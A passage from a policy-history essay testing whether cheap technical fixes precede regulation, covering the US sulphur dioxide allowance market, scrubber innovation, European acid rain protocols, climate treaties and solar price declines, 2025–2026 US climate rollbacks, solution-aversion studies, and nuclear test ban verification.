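The law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. From 1995 it covered the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 some 3,200 units at nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States. Unlike the lead rules, which set a limit per gallon, it capped the units' total emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

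An allowance is a permit to emit one ton. The government gave most of them to utilities for free, and in the first phase a plant received enough to emit 2.5 pounds per million Btu. At the end of the year each plant had to hand in one allowance for every ton its monitors had recorded, or pay a fine of $2,000 for each ton not covered. It could sell spare allowances or save them.

Suppose a plant burns coal containing 40 trillion Btu a year and emits 4 pounds per million Btu, or 80,000 tons in all. It receives 50,000 allowances and must find another 30,000 or cut its emissions. A scrubber that removes 90 percent would prevent 72,000 tons, leaving the plant with 42,000 allowances to sell. The yearly value of the scrubber to its owner is:

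tons removed × price of an allowance

At $300 an allowance, the scrubber is worth building if it costs less than $21.6 million a year. At $100, that limit falls to $7.2 million, and buying allowances or cleaner coal may be cheaper.

Actual prices were much closer to the second figure. The forecasts and early prices below come from Popp, and the later prices from Schmalensee and Stavins.

| | Price per ton | Main influence |
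|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 1995–1999 | $250–350 | Expected cost of compliance |
| Forecast from 2000 | Over $500 | Expected cost under the tighter cap |
| Actual price, mid-1990s | About $100, sometimes less | Cheap low-sulphur coal |
| Peak in 2005 | Over $1,200 | A planned tighter cap, plus disruption to fuel supplies |
| Auction in 2012 | $0.56 | Court rulings and state-level limits |

Much of the early gap between forecast and price came from lower rail rates. Laws of 1976 and 1980 let railways set their own rates, and the average cost of shipping Powder River coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the plants the programme would cover fell between 1985 and 1993, before it took effect. In the first phase, 52 percent of the units relied mainly on switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it with other coal. About 10 percent installed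 scrubbers, and estimates of the scrubbers' share of the emissions reduction range from 28 to 45 percent.

Economists cited by Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early reductions to rail deregulation and two-thirds to the allowance programme. A cheap substitute therefore produced some of the early reductions without an environmental rule, but it would not have produced most of them on its own.

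The programme met its goals. Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, even though they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Compliance was nearly complete. In 1990 some studies projected that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Later estimates put the costs at $0.5–2 billion a year and the benefits at $59–116 billion. Most of the benefits are avoided deaths, because sulphur dioxide also forms harmful fine particles. The estimated benefit to ecosystems is only about $0.5 billion. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than scientists had expected.

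The allowance market did not last. Congress had given the EPA no power to tighten the cap as the evidence on health improved. The agency tried to tighten it through a separate rule in 2005, but a court struck that rule down in 2008 because it did not stop each state from polluting its neighbours. The allowance price fell from $315 to $115 on the day of the ruling. A replacement rule then restricted trading between states so much that allowances became almost worthless.

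### Did rules improve the scrubber?

Taylor and colleagues used patents to compare the effects of regulation and government research funding. They found 2,681 relevant US patents by asking the patent examiner responsible for sulphur controls which categories he searched. Before 1970 inventors typically filed no more than four a year, although the government had been funding research since the 1950s. After 1970 they never filed fewer than 76 a year.

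The study also tested which government actions matched the rises and falls in patenting. In a narrower set of 1,237 patents, the timing of laws and regulations accounted for 64 percent of the variation. Research spending accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in the larger set and had a negligible correlation with the narrower one. One peak came in 1988, although no law had passed. Experts interviewed for the study attributed it to the 1987 bill, which they said had led companies to expect a market.

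The 64 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers decided when inventors were likely to be responding to each law, which gave them some freedom to fit the data, and in the larger set the figure was only 39 percent. Patent counts also leave out some of what public money achieved. Taylor and colleagues describe the EPA's test scrubbers in Kentucky as key to the systems now used worldwide. The jump after 1970 is stronger evidence, and it supports their warning that funding research and waiting is likely to delay improvement or leave it to other countries.

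Popp asked a different question, which was whether the new patents made scrubbers remove more pollution. He took 180 scrubbers and estimated how much relevant knowledge existed when each plant installed its own. To do so he added up past patents, giving a patent granted s years earlier the weight:

e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

The first part reduces the weight as the invention becomes obsolete, and the second increases it as the idea spreads. A patent's weight starts at 0.22, peaks at 0.48 after four years and then declines.

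Patents from before 1990 lowered the cost of running scrubbers but had almost no effect on how much sulphur dioxide they removed. For patents from the 1990s, each year's inventions raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percent. Popp attributes the difference to the 1979 rule, which required most new plants to remove 90 percent and gave them no reward for removing more. Of the scrubbers installed under that rule, 44 percent removed exactly 90 percent and only 17 percent removed more. Under the allowance programme, every extra ton removed was worth money, and 73 percent of new scrubbers removed at least 95 percent.

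This result may reflect what utilities bought more than what engineers could build, since the best scrubbers had already reached 95 percent by 1989. Popp checked whether older inventions had taken longer to spread, by letting a patent's influence peak after 17 years, and still found no effect from them. But that check can't fully distinguish an invention that did not exist from one that nobody had a reason to buy. Either way, scrubbers improved in the ways the rules rewarded, and most of the gain in cost and reliability came before the 1990 law.

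### West Germany turns, Britain resists

The Scandinavian countries, which received much of their sulphur pollution from abroad, pressed for binding cuts throughout the 1970s. Britain and West Germany resisted, so the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution set no limits. It asked its members only to "endeavor to limit" pollution, using the best technology that was "economically feasible".

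West Germany built its first scrubber in 1971, but its main response to air pollution was taller smokestacks. Sprinz and Wahl's *Reversing Course* describes how quickly this changed. In 1979 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues linked sulphur dioxide to dying trees. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on the death of the forests. In 1982 a government report classed 7.7 percent of the country's forest as damaged, and by 1984 the figure was 17 percent. Germans have long seen their forests as part of their national identity, and the new Green Party was taking votes from the established parties.

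In 1983 the government issued an ordinance requiring large power plants, including existing ones, to cut their emissions. It did so during a recession and without proof that sulphur was killing the trees. A research programme of about 660 projects ran alongside the rule, whereas in the United States research had been a reason to postpone regulation. The researchers eventually concluded that air pollution was only one of many causes of forest damage.

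Technology made the ordinance easier to carry out. German companies adapted Japanese scrubbers to local conditions, and in one model a 30 percent cut cost about 1.4 billion marks a year, or 0.05 percent of national income. West Germany's emissions had fallen by more than 30 percent by 1986. But no technology on the market between 1979 and 1983 explains West Germany's reversal, which followed a change in what Germans believed about their forests.

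Adopting a technology from abroad also seems to take more than buying it. In later work on controls for nitrogen oxides, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's rules and not to foreign ones. Countries that regulated late still produced their own inventions, even for technology that others had already developed, and their utilities bought equipment from domestic firms. Companies may therefore not adapt a fix sold in another country until their own country regulates.

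In June 1983 West Germany backed a Nordic proposal to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent. Supporters formed a "30 percent club" in Ottawa the following year, and in 1985 governments signed the Helsinki Protocol, which required them to cut their emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain and the United States did not sign. Negotiators had chosen the 30 percent figure for political reasons, without calculating what lakes or forests needed.

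Britain had used scrubbers longer than any other country. Its environment department was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Thatcher overruled it, according to *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994). Britain also objected to 1980 as the baseline, because its emissions had already fallen since the early 1970s and an earlier baseline would have made the target easy to meet. The dispute was over paying for further cuts, and much of the benefit would have gone to Scandinavia. In 1994 Britain joined a second sulphur protocol, which set a different target for each country, based partly on how much acid its neighbours' ecosystems could tolerate. Reunified Germany accepted a cut of 83 percent by 2000.

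### Can costs and damage predict who will act?

Political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed that a country's position in such talks depends on two things: how much the pollution harms it, and how much the cuts would cost it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, summarise the predictions:

| | Low ecological damage | High ecological damage |
|---|---|---|
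| **Low cost of cuts** | Bystander: little reason to push or resist | Pusher: wants strict rules |
| **High cost of cuts** | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: torn between the two |

Their 1994 study tested this on the Montreal and Helsinki protocols. For ozone, they measured vulnerability partly by skin cancer rates. For acid rain, they used maps of how much acid ecosystems could absorb and estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur as a share of national income. They left out very small countries and, for acid rain, the United States and Canada, which the European monitoring network did not cover.

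The predictions were largely right for ozone, except for West Germany (classed as a dragger) and the United States (classed as an intermediate), which both ended up pushing for controls. For acid rain, the scheme correctly identified only the pushers. Countries in the other three groups mostly did little, whatever their costs. Low costs were not enough to make a country press for a rule if it had no serious damage at home, which again counts against the idea that a cheap fix is sufficient.

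The acid rain test's measure of damage has a weakness. The test used 1991 data to explain positions taken around 1985, assuming that a country's underlying vulnerability had changed little. But West Germany's forests were also vulnerable in 1979, when its government was still resisting controls. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later accepted that perceived risk can change a country's position even when the environment has not changed. Another researcher applied the scheme to 24 countries' positions on climate change and got 11 right. Random guessing among the three positions would have got about eight.

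Cost still mattered in the cases studied. Falling costs made countries more willing to accept stricter ozone rules. On both ozone and acid rain, countries with control equipment to sell favoured stricter rules. By the mid-1980s, West Germany was hoping to export scrubbers and catalytic converters to its neighbours.

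## Climate change: what cheap clean energy has and has not changed

Carbon dioxide is much harder to take out of smoke than sulphur dioxide. Sulphur makes up perhaps 1 to 3 percent of coal, while carbon makes up most of it, and each tonne of carbon burned produces 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A power station that captured all of its carbon dioxide would have to store gas weighing more than the coal it burned. People who think governments wait for a technical fix usually cite climate change as the case where no fix came and policy stalled. Solar power has since become very cheap, so we can now see what happened to policy when part of a remedy arrived.

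### The remedies available in 1988

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that global warming had begun. A conference in Toronto the same month called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Fossil fuels then supplied nearly nine-tenths of the world's commercial energy, and no other fuel could simply replace them in existing cars, furnaces and boilers. Solar panels cost more than $10 a watt in today's money, so people used them mainly where there was no power line.

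Climate change had partial remedies but no ready fix. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power, which it had built to reduce its dependence on imported oil. Better insulation and more efficient engines often paid for themselves. But these measures could not have replaced most fossil fuel at a known and tolerable price.

A few governments acted anyway. Finland taxed carbon dioxide in 1990, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1991. Sweden soon gave its manufacturers a much lower rate, a sign of how much the lack of alternatives limited the policy. Norway's tax led to a new remedy. The state oil company had to separate carbon dioxide from the natural gas at its Sleipner field and would have owed tax on any it released, so in 1996 it began pumping about a million tonnes a year into rock under the North Sea.

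### Three agreements with different obligations

| Agreement | What it bound countries to do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention on Climate Change, 1992 | Report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them | Industrial countries only had the "aim" of returning to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries had to keep within set limits for 2008–2012, on average about 5 percent below 1990 | Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits |
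| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country must submit a plan with its own target every five years and report on progress | Countries do not have to meet the targets they set |

Kyoto is the clearest counterexample of the three to the strong claim. Governments accepted binding national limits when solar panels were still expensive and electric cars were rare. But the limits were modest, and they did not bind the United States, then the largest emitter. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd, the West Virginia senator who had held up acid rain bills in the 1980s, was one of the resolution's two sponsors. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

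Kyoto worked much less well in practice. A country that missed its limit had to make up the difference later, with a 30 percent penalty, but it could withdraw instead, as Canada did when its emissions were far above its limit. The countries that stayed formally met their limits, but some bought credits from abroad to do so, and much of the total reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries after 1990. Global fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012. Unlike the ozone treaty, Kyoto had no trade restrictions to make staying outside expensive.

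The Paris negotiators gave up binding limits to get nearly every country to join. At the last minute the US delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in the sentence on industrial countries' emission targets, because a binding target would have needed the Senate's consent. By 2015 solar power was far cheaper than in 1997, yet the new agreement bound each country to less. Cheap technology may have made governments more willing to promise cuts, but it didn't make them more willing to accept legal limits.

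### How early buyers made solar power cheap

Inflation-adjusted prices for solar panels have fallen by more than 99 percent since the 1970s. The figures for 1976 and 2019 come from a widely used Our World in Data series. The other figures are rounded because published series differ.

| Year | Price per watt | Total capacity installed worldwide (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $106 | 0.0003 |
| 1990 | $10–12 | About 0.3 |
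| 2000 | $5–6 | Just over 1 |
| 2010 | About $2 | About 40 |
| 2019 | $0.38 | About 580 |

By the mid-2020s, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly 10 cents a watt.

Economists describe a decline in price with a learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time cumulative production doubles. The learning rate for the cost of running scrubbers was 17 percent.

Between 1976 and 2019 solar capacity grew by a factor of about 1.9 million, or nearly 21 doublings, while the price fell to 0.36 percent of its starting level. The price therefore fell by an average of about 24 percent with each doubling (the 21st root of 0.0036 is about 0.76), a figure known as the learning rate.

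The learning rate for solar panels depends on the years chosen. A line fitted through all the data gives about 20 percent, while the rate from 2010 to 2019 was about 35 percent. In the mid-2000s the price hardly fell, because there wasn't enough purified silicon to meet demand for panels. We also can't conclude from a learning rate that production caused the decline, since both production and general technical knowledge grew steadily over the same decades.

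Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik took a more direct approach in a 2018 study, *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*. They calculated how much changes in factors such as silicon use, cell efficiency and factory size had each reduced the cost of a panel between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60 percent of the decline to policies that expanded the market. Publicly funded research also contributed, but much of the saving came from larger factories and companies' own research, which companies invested in because they expected to sell more panels.

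Governments created most of that demand. From 1994 Japan paid up to half the cost of a home solar system and reduced the subsidy as prices fell. A decade later, Japanese companies made about half of the world's solar cells. In 2000 Germany passed a law that required grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at a fixed price, initially about 51 euro cents a kilowatt-hour. This was many times the wholesale price of electricity, and households paid the difference through their bills. The contracts Germany signed in the following decade committed customers to more than €100 billion.

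A guaranteed price for solar power let a homeowner or farmer borrow to buy panels, and the surge in orders attracted manufacturers in China. Cheap loans from state banks and help from local governments allowed them to build very large factories. At first they exported most of their panels, largely to Europe. When European governments cut their payments after 2010, China introduced its own national purchase guarantee in 2011 and soon became the largest solar market.

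The early purchases were unusually valuable because so little solar capacity had been installed. In 2000, one extra gigawatt would have nearly doubled the total ever installed and, at a learning rate of 20 percent, cut the price by almost a fifth. In 2019, the same gigawatt would have added less than 0.2 percent to the total. The early buyers paid for a price decline that later buyers everywhere received for free, and no single company would have had a reason to do that.

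Cheap solar power therefore came after policy. But Germany's law was only partly a response to climate warnings. Its supporters also wanted to replace nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Japan had begun its solar research in 1974 because of the oil crisis. The laws were easier to pass than limits on emissions would have been, since they paid people to use the new technology and left coal plants running.

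### Do clean industries win stricter rules?

Jonas Meckling and three colleagues argued in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Science, 2015) that an industry created by a subsidy may then lobby for more climate policy. They found that about two-thirds of governments with a carbon tax or permit market had first supported renewable energy through purchase guarantees or a required share of electricity. A carbon tax imposes costs on many established companies and has few organised supporters. Support for renewables concentrates its benefits on renewable energy companies, and once these companies exist, they gain from a carbon tax on their competitors.

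California is their most persuasive example. In 2010 oil companies paid for a ballot measure to suspend the state's climate law. Clean energy companies and their investors helped fund the opposition, and voters rejected the measure by a wide margin.

Tobias Schmidt and Sebastian Sewerin described the same cycle in a 2017 commentary, *Technology as a Driver of Climate and Energy Politics*. They argued that a policy can make a technology cheaper, which changes what companies and voters want and therefore what the next government can adopt. They thought the falling cost of renewables had helped make the Paris Agreement possible. They gave examples of the cycle but did not measure how often it occurs.

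The order of adoption is also weak evidence of cause. A government that cares about the climate might start with popular measures and move to unpopular ones later, even if the new industries had no influence. One-third of the governments with carbon pricing had not followed the sequence, and the Nordic countries taxed carbon before they had much of a wind or solar industry. A better test is whether the companies can protect a policy when a government that opposes it takes office.

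Germany is an example of how cheap technology can weaken this support. As panels became cheaper, so many people installed them that the cost to electricity customers soared. In 2012 the government sharply cut its payments for solar power, despite protests from German solar companies. Chinese competitors were already taking those companies' sales, and employment in the industry fell by more than half within a few years. Countries that buy a cheap substitute from abroad may lower their emissions without gaining a strong lobby.

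### The American reversals of 2025 and 2026

Congress has never passed a general limit on carbon dioxide. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009 to create a market in emissions permits, but the bill failed in the Senate. President Obama's Clean Power Plan was later meant to cut power stations' emissions to 32 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, and it never took effect. Power stations met the target by about 2019 anyway, mainly because cheap natural gas, wind and solar had replaced coal. This is good evidence that cheap technology can sometimes achieve what a rule would have required, at least when the rule requires little more than the existing trend.

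In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered large tax credits for clean energy, electric cars and the factories that make them. No Republican voted for it. Much of the investment went to Republican districts, and the law's supporters hoped this would make it hard to repeal. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter urging their leaders to protect the energy credits.

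Nearly all of them voted that July for the repeal, which was part of President Trump's tax and spending law. The law passed the House by 218 to 214. It ended the credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars on September 30, 2025, and the credit for home solar at the end of that year. Wind and solar farms could still qualify if construction began by July 4, 2026, or if they were running by the end of 2027. The industry won some concessions. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and geothermal energy lasted longer, and the Senate dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects.

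The contrast with leaded gasoline may help explain this weakness. Refiners had defended a limit that also bound their competitors, but American clean energy companies were mostly defending their own subsidies, which a Congress seeking money for tax cuts could take away. A subsidy also gives older companies no reason to change sides unless they receive it.

Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The exit took effect on January 27, 2026, after the required year's notice. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. Leaving Paris changed few domestic legal duties, since the agreement had never required the United States to meet its target.

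The third reversal went further. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding", like the later one on leaded aviation fuel, had obliged the government to write a rule, in this case for emissions from new cars. The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act did not authorise limits on these emissions and that regulating vehicles would be "futile".

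The courts have not yet decided whether this was legal. Opponents filed the first lawsuit on February 18, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by a critic of climate regulation. On April 22 the D.C. Circuit set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for arguments on the main question. On July 29 about 20 states, several large cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) quotes their complaint that, between the proposal and the final rule, the EPA replaced the analysis behind its "futility" argument, using methods and data it had not previously disclosed. Menton thinks their real aim is to delay a ruling until a Democrat might be president.

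The administration has continued to repeal other limits. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes one repeal as legal groundwork for abandoning climate regulation entirely. But *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reported in August that a pending case might hold up the next major step.

These reversals happened when solar panels and batteries were cheaper than they had been when Congress passed the subsidies. Much of the remedy for electricity was competitively priced, yet the national government was removing rules while emissions continued. This is strong evidence against the idea that a ready fix is sufficient for policy, but less evidence against the weak claim that a ready fix makes policy more likely. The change of government explains when the reversals happened, much as a change of government explained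 the timing of the acid rain law.

### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

Some opponents may object more to the kind of remedy than to its price. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, ran four studies to test whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, and then read about a policy to address the warming. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of regulation, while others read about a policy that relied on the free market, for example through new green technology.

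Republicans' beliefs about the warming itself depended heavily on the proposed remedy. According to Duke Today (2014), 22 percent expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement predicted when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was the free market. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two. Another of the four studies found a similar reaction on the left, where supporters of gun control took violent break-ins less seriously when the suggested remedy was looser gun laws.

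This is some of the best evidence for one part of the weak claim, that people pay more attention to a problem if they think it has an acceptable solution. Alvin Weinberg suspected something similar about nuclear power and the energy crisis. But the free-market policy in the experiment involved both new technology and less government, so the experiment cannot show which one the Republicans preferred. If they mainly objected to government control, a cheap substitute would reassure them only as long as nobody required its use.

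Later studies found related effects. Graham Dixon, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Polarized Opinion on Climate Change and Messages that Move Conservatives* (2017), described a survey experiment in which a message about free-market solutions seemed to make conservatives more accepting of climate science, while messages about scientific consensus or religious values did little. The free-market message may have put off liberals. *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 Americans, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of COVID-19 when they read about government regulations, and that liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when they read about market-oriented solutions.

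Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) extended the idea to how important people think an issue is. They proposed that people also exaggerate a problem when they like its solution, a tendency the researchers call "solution attraction". If so, some of the people most worried about a danger may be worried partly because they already wanted the remedy.

Survey data fit the theory but can't confirm it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or permit market among both Democrats and Republicans. They noted that opposition to the policy might be reducing belief, whereas the usual assumption is that disbelief causes the opposition.

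A larger experiment found no sign of a related kind of self-deception. Lasse Stötzer and Florian Zimmermann gave some of their 4,000 American participants $20 to divide between two climate organisations, while others could keep the money. Nearly half of the second group kept it, but the group did not become more sceptical about climate change, as would be expected if people deny it to excuse their own behaviour, according to the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers?* (2024). Keeping $20 is different from opposing a law, so this does not contradict Campbell and Kay. Zimmermann did see some signs that denial is part of certain groups' political identity. Another explanation for the original experiment's results, then, is that Republicans may have recognised the carbon tax as the other party's idea and answered accordingly.

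The 33-point gap is probably much larger than any real campaign could produce. In experiments, climate messages usually change people's opinions only slightly, and they change support for policy even less than belief. Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing arguments.

American history is a rough test of whether a better remedy reduces doubt. Megan Mullin, a political scientist whom the Niskanen Center also interviewed, said that Democrats and Republicans did not differ on climate change when it first became a public issue, but grew far apart over the next 25 years. The price of solar panels fell by more than 90 percent in that time, so cheaper technology clearly did not prevent the split. Mullin noted that voters prefer policies with less visible costs, such as subsidies, which may be why Congress passed tax credits after failing to pass a carbon price.

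### Emissions in 2026

Cheap clean energy has had a clearer effect on emissions than on American law. Total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, grew 1.7 percent a year in the decade before last but only 0.3 percent a year in the last decade, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China.

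The Global Carbon Budget team projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The range is from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent, according to Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026). Part of the projected fall comes from oil emissions, which are down 1.9 percent, probably because the Iran conflict disrupted supplies and raised prices. Coal emissions are up 0.6 percent.

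| | Projected change in fossil emissions, 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.3% |
| European Union | −1.5% |
| India | +4.4% |
| World | −0.4% |

The American figure is weak evidence of the repeals' effects, because its main cause was a fall in coal use, which high gas prices and cold weather had raised in 2025. Power stations and cars last for decades, so the effects of the lost tax credits will take longer to appear.

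Emissions from land use are rising this year, partly because of peat fires in Southeast Asia. They bring total CO2 emissions to 43.3 billion tonnes, the highest of any year (Katz-Rosene, 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*). At that rate, the world will use up the remaining carbon budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C in less than four years.

Even when a substitute becomes cheap, the old product can stay in use if total demand keeps growing. If clean energy meets two-thirds of new demand, fossil fuels still supply the other third, and existing coal plants keep running. A binding limit would keep emissions from rising even as demand grew, as the sulphur cap did while Americans were burning more coal each year. The Global Carbon Budget suggests that faster growth in clean energy could also do this within a few years. Solar panels alone cannot replace fossil fuels,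 because steelworks, cement kilns and long-haul aircraft still have no equally cheap alternative.

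## Nuclear test and biological weapons treaties: rules and the means to check them

A government can stop testing nuclear weapons or making biological weapons without a substitute for them, but it may not be able to tell whether its rivals have stopped too. The technical fix in arms control is therefore a method of verification. Two treaties show whether such a method must exist before governments can adopt a rule or only before the rule can work. This also matters for the argument that nobody could verify limits on AI development.

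### Telling explosions from earthquakes

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, almost double the prediction. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. Protests against testing spread, and from 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a ban, with controls to be arranged after testing stopped. The United States and Britain wanted controls first because they thought a closed society could test in secret. The US State Department's history *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* calls verification the "central and most persistent barrier" to an agreement.

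Explosions in the air or the sea give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris that other countries can detect from far away. A deeply buried explosion may produce only seismic waves, as an earthquake does. When Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva in 1958, they had one accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down. If the signal is weak, background noise can hide that first movement.

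The experts recommended about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. Although they had data from only one underground nuclear test, they expected this network to identify 90 percent of underground events as large as a 5-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

The next American tests made the problem look much worse than it was. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that only two of the eight underground explosions in that series produced useful amounts of seismic data. Using this limited data, an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, seismologists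 knew that the real number was about zero.

Part of the error came from the formula that converted an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons, into seismic magnitude, m:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

In 1960 the United States offered to ban only those underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which this formula equates to 19 kilotons. But the relationship depends on the local rock. For the main Soviet test site, seismologists later found:

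m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

There, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to just 2.5 kilotons. The American offer would have restricted Soviet testing far more than its authors realised.

Theorists also worried about cheating. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could make the explosion's seismic signal 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement was spending money on ways to evade it.

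Meanwhile all three powers had stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume testing. It had obviously been preparing for some time.

### Three inspections or seven

The two sides spent years bargaining over how many suspicious events in the Soviet Union foreign inspectors could visit each year.

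| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| 1963 | 7 | No more than 3 |

President Kennedy would have considered six or even five on-site inspections a year, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there were 12, some of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test.

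| Secret tests among the 12 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 45% | 85% |

Even three inspections would have made a series of secret tests risky. Seismologists could not determine scientifically whether a 45 percent chance of catching a cheat was enough. Richards and Zavales similarly argue that, throughout the debate, governments kept asking technical experts to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable, which is a political question.

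Both governments also had reasons to resist a full test ban, and better instruments would not have removed them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position". The American military chiefs believed the country needed to keep testing to stay ahead. Even if the negotiators had agreed on the number of inspections, Kennedy probably could not have won the two-thirds of the Senate he needed for a full ban.

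In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, the other banning only tests in the air, in space and under water and requiring none. Khrushchev rejected both, but in July 1963 he accepted the second approach, and negotiators agreed on a text within ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, has no verification provisions. Each side relied on its own instruments to detect tests in the three banned environments, where it trusted them to work. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

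The limits of verification therefore determined what the treaty covered, but the parties could also replace the tests they gave up with underground ones, which served most of the same purposes without the fallout. American weapons scientists had developed underground testing in the late 1950s, partly because concern about fallout was delaying their open-air tests by up to three weeks at a time while they waited for the right wind. The military chiefs supported the treaty only if an extensive underground programme continued. This fits the weak claim that a ready fix makes a rule more likely.

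The treaty reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Better instruments without a treaty

The failed negotiations helped produce the missing technology. In 1959 an American panel recommended raising annual spending on seismology from about $0.7 million to about $18 million. The government provided the money, which paid for some 125 standardised stations around the world. It was motivated only partly by the prospect of a treaty, since it also wanted to learn about foreign weapons. Still, the case resembles that of CFC substitutes, where research followed the threat of regulation.

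Better records soon cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Seismologists also learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing different kinds of waves, since an earthquake usually sends stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion of the same magnitude does. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

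But governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. This long delay is the best evidence that verification was never the only obstacle. Some opponents also demanded stricter verification than any instrument could provide. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called a verifiable full ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could rule out very small explosions.

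At the end of the Cold War, politics changed faster than the instruments. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union for the first time let American scientists run seismic stations near its main test site (Cochran, 1988). The United States stopped testing in 1992. Talks in Geneva on a comprehensive treaty ended in August 1996 without the unanimous agreement the forum's rules required (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

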